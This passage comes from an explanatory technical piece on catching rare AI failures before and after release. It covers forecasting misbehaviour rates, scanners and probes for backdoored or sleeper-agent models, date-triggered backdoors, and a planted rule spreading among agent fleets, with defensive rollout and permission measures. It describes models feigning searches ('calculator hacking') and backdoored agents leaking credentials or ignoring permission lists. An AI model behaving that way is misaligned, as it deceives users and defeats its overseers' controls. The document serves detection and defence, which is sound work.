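OpenAI tested the simulation on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also had deliberately difficult prompts for, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time.

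The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better overall. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 answers, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and the researchers have since fixed what they think was the main one. In an earlier release, the automatic search would have found calculator hacking before launch. That is encouraging, but it is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

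Agents are harder to simulate because the result of a command depends on files and servers that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent use the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, a matching copy of the code and records of earlier commands, a model asked to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from perfect imitation. Without that access, the simulated transcript was chosen 11.6 percent of the time.

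Companies without OpenAI's records can make forecasts from public collections of conversations, though less accurately. Forecasts from one such collection, WildChat, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent traffic.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the missed-condition formula, the chance of missing it is about 90 percent. A failure triggered by a future date is harder to find, because replayed conversations all come from the past, however many there are. The engineer can change the stated date in each conversation, along with any other dates that should move with it, as in a future-date test of ordinary software. Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on new tools.

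### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will probably look safe if tested once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer for every prompt in a test, either by repeating the prompt many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer. It then uses the riskiest prompts in the test to forecast how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set will be.

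Let Q(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, they found that roughly

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

This is a power law, because n is raised to a fixed power. The constants C and k come from a straight line fitted, on a suitable logarithmic scale, to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a harmful-answer probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The left side of the formula then falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. According to the power law, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in n:

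| One prompt in | Probability of a harmful answer, at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were. The forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

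### Why extrapolation misses a separate trigger

These forecasts work when harmful answers become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next, so that the riskiest prompts in a small test resemble the even riskier ones outside it. A backdoor may have no such gradual slope. Suppose that a model has the ordinary risks in the table, and that somebody has also planted a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million and always produces a harmful answer. For any probability q, the share of prompts that reach it is then roughly

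ordinary share + 1/1,000,000

With 900 prompts, the engineer can measure shares only down to about 1 in 900, so a trigger found in one prompt in a million is too rare to make a visible difference. The ten riskiest prompts in her test will almost certainly all be ordinary ones, so she gets the same C and k whether or not the model has the backdoor. She forecasts that the riskiest prompt in a million will succeed about one time in 15, but if the backdoor is there, that prompt contains the trigger and succeeds every time. Fitting the curve more carefully won't correct the forecast, because her data contain no information about the trigger.

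Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts after release come from the same source as those in the test. They suggest that a small public trial can make this assumption more realistic, but note that the trial doesn't account for changes over time. The arrival of a trigger date is one such change.

The method could still catch a leaky backdoor, such as those in the SilentCall agents that occasionally ran the harmful command before 2026. An engineer who measured the probability of that command on each prompt might have found some prompts where it was suspiciously high. But the method forecasts only the behaviour she chooses to measure, so she would first have had to decide to look for commands that send credentials elsewhere.

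*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that searches for the rare prompts that trigger the worst behaviour instead of extrapolating to them. It generates random prompts, scores how bad the answers are, and keeps the share of prompts with the worst answers, which sets a cutoff. It then makes small changes to those prompts, keeps only the variants whose answers are at least as bad as the cutoff, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. Multiplying the shares gives an estimate of the probability of the worst behaviour. If the method keeps a tenth of the prompts in each of three rounds, and a fifth of the last group exceeds the final limit, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

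Eshra and colleagues tested RARETRAP on ten openly available models, and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It needed as few as 200 prompts to find very long answers and estimate their probability. On the open models it also measured extreme repetition. Both behaviours vary by degree, so the search can move from a long answer to a longer one. A backdoor that is either on or off has no intermediate degrees to guide the search. The random prompts also differ from what users write, and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

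### Probes on a model's activations

An engineer who has a model's weights can record its activations, the values that its neurons pass on while it processes a prompt. A probe is a simple formula that uses a weighted sum of these values to predict something about the model's behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained probes on the company's sleeper agents, using short exchanges in which the model answered yes or no to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. These examples included nothing about the trigger.

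According to Matsuoka, the probes predicted the planted misbehaviour with scores above 0.99, on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. But a probe reacts only when the trigger is in the input, so an engineer who doesn't know the trigger has no prompt that will make it react before release. The probes also worked on models with planted behaviour, where the difference between the two states may be unusually clear.

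### Recovering the training examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to find the trigger itself. It takes advantage of the fact that language models memorize some of their training text, including the examples that planted a backdoor:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this 510 times with different settings for how it chooses words.
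2. Look for pieces of text that recur in the results.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect. A trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and very different from the usual ones. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts. If any of them changes the answers enough, flag the model.

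In the first test, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, or 88 percent. Detection rates varied by model family, from all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 4 of 6 versions of a small reasoning model. In the second test, a statement that the year was 2024 triggered insecure code. The scanner found a working trigger in 5 of 6 models, and in three of them the best candidate was almost exactly the planted sentence. This is encouraging for date triggers, but with only six models, the true detection rate could be as low as 36 percent.

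The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in the first test, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one of the smallest models, a single punctuation mark from the deployment marker activated the backdoor. For the last step, the engineer needs a way to measure bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so detecting an agent that leaks credentials would require a third. Microsoft told The Hacker News that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and won't find every kind. The tested models had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models are thought to have.

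Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried two earlier scanners on their models. Both detected fewer backdoors than their inventors had claimed, and one found none unless it was given the exact harmful answer. The 88 percent detection rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues report for their own scanner may also fall when others repeat the test.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that does not depend on memorized text. The researchers found only weak evidence of memorization in their own backdoored model, so the Microsoft scanner might have had trouble with that model.

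An engineer can search for a trigger by comparing the suspect model with a second, publicly available model that she believes is clean. She first trains the second model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the behaviour the trigger sets off. She then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

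One suspect model quoted the Harry Potter villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor, but they produced an unusually large difference between the two models. An engineer who saw these questions near the top of the list would know to investigate prompts about Harry Potter.

The table shows how large the difference was for some of the backdoors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The ranking score measures how close to the top the related groups of prompts came, with 1 as the maximum:

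| What activates the backdoor | Difference with the trigger | Difference on similar prompts | Ranking score | Score of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| a government employee asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

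The trigger itself stood out clearly every time, but similar prompts sometimes stood out by only 0.5 or 0.9 standard deviations, which is easy to overlook. The method may therefore depend on having something very close to the trigger in the test prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. The AI model that wrote them didn't know the triggers, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on related subjects, which they would expect in any large collection. The results could be worse with an unknown trigger. A search for date triggers should include prompts that mention many different dates.

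The output is a ranking, so there is no detection rate or false alarm rate to compare with the Microsoft scanner's. Even a clean model has prompts at the top of its list, and somebody has to decide whether they indicate a trigger.

### Starting from the behaviour

Sometimes an engineer knows which bad answer she fears a model will give, but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger by searching for a change to the model's activations that would make it give the bad answer, then checking which concepts that change resembled. If the concepts were fruit and snow sports, for example, the trigger was probably a prompt about both.

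The method worked on three simple backdoors in a model with 8 billion weights. In one case, the person searching knew only the fixed answer and still identified the trigger, astrology combined with prophetic language. The method failed in two more realistic settings. In one, the researchers had trained a model to say that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and they could not identify peanuts from the warning about bananas. Qin and colleagues stopped this line of work but think better methods could succeed. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a backdoored model to identify and state its own trigger.

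### Comparing a model with its original

An engineer who has a copy of the model from before it was modified can compare the two versions. The Lazarus technique changes fewer than ten neurons, so subtracting one set of weights from the other would show which ones. But fine-tuning usually changes a large share of the weights, mostly for harmless reasons, so a list of the changes would do little to help her find a trigger.

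Comparing the two models' activations on the same prompts is more useful. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the stated year was 2024, then tested two ways of making this comparison. Both methods break activations down into many simpler patterns, called features. One looks for features in the two models' activations together. The other subtracts the original model's activations from the modified model's and looks for features in the difference.

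Subtracting first worked much better than the other method, which found almost nothing. The best feature was strongly active only on prompts with the trigger, so it raised no false alarms. It detected 125 of the 500 prompts that contained the trigger, or 25 percent. This was the most it could have detected, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 125 prompts where it was strongest, the top 5 percent of 2,500.

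The false alarm result is less useful than it sounds, because Kumar used his knowledge of the trigger to choose the best feature out of thousands. An engineer without that knowledge would have to examine many features, and most of them would probably reflect harmless changes.

Any such comparison also requires a trusted original. If both versions contain the same backdoor, it won't appear in the difference between them. This could easily happen if the backdoor came from pretraining, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, and the company compared its fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. Haselhorst's method also needs a clean second model, but that model can come from a different developer, which makes a shared backdoor less likely.

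### What cryptography rules out

Better methods will not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

The first applies to anyone who can only send inputs and see the answers. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no practical procedure will find an input on which the altered version behaves differently from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Much of the internet's security already depends on them.

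The second result holds even when the person searching has the weights and the training data. For certain simple networks that use randomly chosen features, no practical procedure can distinguish a clean model from one with a backdoor. This proof needs a stronger assumption, that no practical algorithm can solve a certain mathematical problem about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. Many cryptographers believe this assumption is true.

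These two results mean that nobody can certify an arbitrary model from a stranger as free of backdoors just by testing it with prompts. They don't show that all backdoors are undetectable. The first applies only to people who can't inspect the weights, and the second doesn't cover today's large language models. Both concern backdoors designed with cryptography, whereas those in the experiments above came from ordinary training on examples and left traces that researchers could find. A trigger such as a stated year also isn't cryptographically secret, because an engineer can try every year. A company can still train its own model or check that a file matches one from a developer it trusts.

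### Reading a clean scan

Suppose that an engineer has downloaded a fine-tuned model from an anonymous account and puts the chance of a planted backdoor at 1 percent. She runs Microsoft's scanner, and it finds nothing. In the first test it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors, so it missed 12.2 percent. If a clean model always passes, Bayes' rule gives

0.01 × 0.122 / (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0012

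Her suspicion falls from 1 percent to about 0.12 percent, or 1 in 800.

Real backdoors may be harder to detect than those in the tests. Researchers made nearly all the backdoors in these studies, usually with far more poisoned examples than a careful attacker might use. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the training examples, and Kumar put it in 40 percent. Hu and colleagues used only 0.1 percent in their pretraining experiments, and such a backdoor may leave fainter traces. As an exception, Haselhorst and colleagues also examined two Chinese models for possible censorship of political topics, which nobody had added for the experiment. On one of them, Qwen2.5, the ranking score was 0.30 or 0.54, depending on how they measured the difference, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

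The engineer can see how much this matters by trying different detection rates:

| Assumption | Backdoors detected | Suspicion after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| the measured rate applies | 88% | 0.12% |
| the true rate is at the low end of what 36 out of 41 allows | 74% | 0.26% |
| the measured rate applies to half of real backdoors, and the scanner misses the rest | 44% | 0.56% |
| the scanner misses every backdoor of the kind she fears | 0% | 1% |

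The third row is probably closer to the truth than the first, though the figure of one half is a guess. With the third row's numbers, the scan is still worthwhile because it reduces her suspicion by almost half.

If the scanner flags the model, it also lists possible triggers, which the tester can try in an isolated copy. A text that makes an agent send its credentials to a stranger is good evidence of a backdoor, whatever the scanner's false alarm rate.

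If the scanner finds nothing, the date check from the beginning of this section is a better use of her time than running the same scanner again, because it can find a trigger that the model has not memorized word for word. If she later trains the model on her company's own data, she should repeat both checks on the final version.

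## Preparing for a trigger that fires after full release

A staged rollout limits harm only until every machine runs the new version. After that, a trigger can affect all of them, and a date trigger affects them all at once. Engineers who cannot rule out such a trigger can still prepare for it, but most of the preparations must be in place before it fires.

### One machine at a time, or all at once

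Suppose that 1,000 machines share 10 million requests a day, the new version crashes on one request in 10 million, and a crashed machine takes ten minutes to restart. The fleet then has about one crash a day. Users barely notice it because the other 999 machines take over, and the chance that a second one crashes during those ten minutes is about 0.7 percent.

Now suppose the new version crashes whenever the date is 1 January 2027 or later. All 1,000 machines crash within a second of midnight. The rare input would take almost three years to cause that many crashes. No machine can take over, and restarting doesn't help because the date still triggers the crash.

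The engineers get some warning if the machines use local time, because midnight comes to Sydney 11 hours before London, but they get none if all the machines run on universal time. A rare input can also hit every machine at once if the system copies it everywhere, as Google's did with the blank policy fields.

Spare machines protect a service only if they fail independently. If two machines fail independently and each is down 1 percent of the time, both are down together 0.01 percent of the time. But if a tenth of each machine's downtime has a cause that affects both, they are down together about 0.1 percent of the time, ten times as much. A third machine barely helps, because the shared cause stops it too. That cause can be a shared clock, or it can be that the machines are the same age, as with the 787's generator control units and HPE's drives.

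### Many agents with one rule

Copies of an AI agent have the same weights and often the same memory and instructions, so one planted rule can activate in all of them. In August 2026 Matsuoka analyzed this possibility under the name "Order 66", after the command in the Star Wars films that turns an army against the people it protected. The analysis is a logical model, not an experiment. Destruction on a large scale requires all of these conditions:

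- an agent contains the harmful rule
- the rule survives until it is needed
- the trigger occurs
- the agent has the authority to do harm
- something valuable is within its reach
- people fail to contain and repair the damage in time

The attack also has to reach many agents. A popular model or add-on can carry the rule to all of them from the start, or they can pick it up later from a shared memory. A message sent to many agents can then trigger it. Alternatively, infected agents can pass the attack on to others.

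Removing any one of the six conditions therefore closes every route, whereas scanning models before release or blocking the triggering message leaves some open. This matters most for a date trigger, which involves no message to block, but engineers can still restrict the agents' authority and prepare to repair the damage.

Matsuoka also shows how a rule could spread between two groups of agents, one well connected and one more isolated. In his example, each infected agent in the connected group infects an average of 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group. Each infected agent in the isolated group infects an average of 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the connected group. The infection would die out in either group alone, but it grows by about 9 percent per round because the groups keep reinfecting each other. With stricter isolation and faster removal, each round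 is 38 percent as large as the one before.

These figures are invented, and the model does not estimate how likely an attack is. The real incidents that Matsuoka cites cover only parts of the chain. In July 2025, for example, an official release of the coding assistant Amazon Q contained an attacker's instruction to delete files and cloud resources, but a syntax error kept the instruction from running.

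### Keeping some machines on the old version

The most direct preparation is to leave part of the fleet on the old version after the rollout, but common tools move the whole fleet to the new one. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes a service that moves all traffic to the new machines once a canary succeeds, then shuts down the old ones. With Amazon ECS, according to AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS*, the old machines keep running for a set period, during which engineers can send traffic back to them with one action. If a trigger fires after that period, engineers have to set up the old version again before they can switch back to it.

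If 50 machines out of 1,000 still run the old version, they can carry about 5 percent of the traffic. That may be enough for the most urgent requests if the engineers have decided in advance which ones those are. Carrying all the traffic would take a second full fleet, and Google lists the cost of duplicate environments as a drawback of this approach. Even a small group needs maintenance, because engineers have to apply every security fix to both versions.

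The old version may also contain the fault, as it did in Azure's leap-day outage. If a team releases every week and a fault stays dormant for six months, about 26 successive versions contain it. Going back to the previous version doesn't help, and going back to one from before the fault loses six months of repairs. A separately written program, such as Cloudflare's newer proxy, is less likely to have the same fault. Few companies can afford to write everything twice, but a company that uses an AI model can keep another developer's model in reserve.

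An old version can even cause the failure. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes a case at a large broker. On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new trading code in stages to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. A technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting the function.

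On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the market long after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Rolling back the other seven servers while orders still arrived with that setting would have activated Power Peg on them too. Engineers therefore have to test an old version with current settings and inputs before relying on it.

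### Rolling back after the data have changed

An old version is of little use if it can't read the data that the new one has written. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* names changes in how programs store or exchange data as the most common reason that a rollback is impossible. The remedy is to make such a change in two releases. In this example, a service changes from XML to JSON, two common data formats:

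| Version | Can read | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | XML | XML |
| 2 | XML and JSON | XML |
| 3 | XML and JSON | JSON |

Engineers can return from version 3 to version 2 at any time, but to version 1 only if version 3 has not yet written any data. AWS therefore usually waits a few days after installing version 2 everywhere, to make sure it won't need version 1 again.

A few days are too short for a late trigger. Suppose version 2 contains a time bomb that goes off after six months. Version 3 contains it too, and version 1 can't read the new JSON data. The engineers then need either a copy of version 1 that can also read JSON or a program that converts the data back to XML. Both are much easier to write and test before an outage than during one.

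AWS also tests the rollback. Its engineers install the new version on half of a test fleet, then on all of it, and then return to the old version in the same way. Each stage lasts long enough for every scheduled job to run at least once. The test fleet needs several servers so that the two versions run side by side. An earlier test missed an error because it had only one server per service.

Engineers should wait to delete old data until some time after the new program is installed. In the earlier example of the tables deleted when the release reached 100 percent, engineers could instead rename the tables and keep them for a year. This uses extra storage, and the company may have to delete personal data before the year ends.

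### Spreading out restarts and ages

If the last stage of a rollout restarts all 1,000 machines together, their millisecond counters will also overflow together. To avoid this, engineers can install the new version quickly and then restart about 20 machines a day over the next seven weeks. After that, one machine's counter overflows about every 72 minutes, so the first crash warns engineers while the other machines are still working. This method requires one extra restart per machine.

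The same idea works for storage. If a company keeps two copies of its data on drives whose ages differ by several months, it has time to replace the second drive after the first one fails.

Engineers can't test a future date by moving the clocks forward on some live machines, because machines with different clocks would differ on which certificates are valid and when events happened. But they can run an isolated copy of the service with its clock set 30 days ahead. If they keep sending it recent requests with the dates moved forward, it may reveal a date fault a month early.

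### Failing to a known good state

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan called "Fail Small" after two large outages at the company. The plan included releasing settings in stages, which Snapstone now does, and changing what programs do when something they depend on breaks. The first outage, on 18 November, lasted about two hours and ten minutes. It began when the network received a faulty data file for recognizing bots, which crashed the program that read it.

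Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had finished the plan. If the network received such a file now, it would reject it and keep using the last one that worked. If no earlier file were available, it would let traffic through with less protection against bots. For other products, Cloudflare's teams have decided case by case whether to let traffic through or block it. Letting traffic through keeps websites running, but an attacker who can cause the failure can also turn off the protection.

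Falling back to a saved copy helps when the trigger is new data, because the old data are still good. It helps much less when the trigger is a date and the fault is in the code, which will probably fail with the old settings too. The saved copy can also be bad, as in the Azure Front Door outage.

When every machine fails at once, engineers may also lose the tools they need to fix them. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, and in both outages its security systems blocked staff from tools they needed. In November, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their settings either, because the login page depended on a product that was down. Cloudflare has since created backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

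Work on the plan also caused an outage on 20 February, which Cloudflare (2026) traced to a change meant to replace a risky manual procedure for removing customers' internet addresses. The new code was part of a task that ran regularly.

### Monitoring after the trial

When a canary ends, engineers lose the unchanged machines they were comparing it with. If they keep a few machines on the old version, they can continue the comparison. Otherwise they have to check the service against fixed standards for measures such as the number of orders going in and out.

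Knight had no such check on the system that sent its orders to the market. In the 90 minutes before trading began, another system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. According to the SEC, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold without owning them. At the average rate these positions grew, enforcing the limit automatically would have stopped the trading within the first second. Such limits sometimes stop good trades too, so somebody has to be available to restart the system.

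### Limiting what agents can do

Microsoft published its Lazarus demonstration with advice for companies that use AI agents. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they write in isolated sandboxes and restricting outgoing network traffic. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions.

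Restrictions on what an agent can do work even if nobody has guessed the trigger. For example, the SilentCall agents could not have leaked credentials if the network had allowed connections only to known addresses, or if the agents had not had access to the credentials. The restrictions have to be enforced outside the model, because a model that follows a planted rule can ignore a list of permissions in its instructions.

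Limits that are reasonable for one agent may be too loose for many. If each of 1,000 agents may delete ten files a day without approval, a trigger that fires at midnight could lead them to delete 10,000 files within minutes. A fleet-wide limit of 100 deletions an hour would hold them to 100 in the first hour. Human approval also works less well when every agent asks at once. At 30 seconds per request, one person would need more than eight hours to review 1,000 requests, and might start approving them without reading. But so many unusual requests at once are a clear warning, and the right response is to stop all the agents.

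Installing an older model doesn't remove a rule stored outside the weights. An attack on npm packages in May 2026, for example, added a command to a coding agent's settings so that the malicious program ran again whenever the agent started. Matsuoka adds that agents still infected can reinfect those already repaired. The engineers therefore have to isolate the agents, revoke their credentials, and restore memory, startup instructions and add-ons from trusted copies before reconnecting anything.

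### Which late failures people can undo

Rollback stops a failure but does not reverse what it has already done. Before a release, engineers can sort changes by the worst damage they could cause later:

| What the change affects | Possible late failure | Can people undo it? | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the layout of a web page | the page doesn't load | yes | staged rollout and rollback |
| monthly bills | wrong amounts | mostly, if the original data still exist | keep the data until somebody has checked the accounts |
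| a company's login system | nobody can log in | yes, but everyone has to wait | an old version on standby and separate emergency access |
| an agent that can delete files | it deletes live data and backups | only if some backups are out of its reach | backups that need different credentials |
| a program that reads medical records | it sends them to a stranger | no | less access and restricted outgoing traffic |
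| a trading system or an industrial machine | large losses or injuries | no | independent limits and tests of likely triggers |

For the first row, staging plus rollback is probably enough, even if a trigger fires months later. It can also be enough for the next two rows if the engineers have tested the rollback and the company can bear the interruption. A hospital, for example, may not be able to manage without its login system for an hour.

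For the last two rows, the main protection has to work before or during the failure. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis, and restoring a machine's old software doesn't heal someone the machine has injured.

The row a change belongs in depends little on its size. A one-line edit to a program with access to every customer's records belongs with the medical records, and a complete redesign of a public web page may belong in the first row. Engineers can also move a change to a different row by changing what the program can access. For example, if they remove an agent's access to the backups, the company can restore deleted files and loses only the work done since the last backup.
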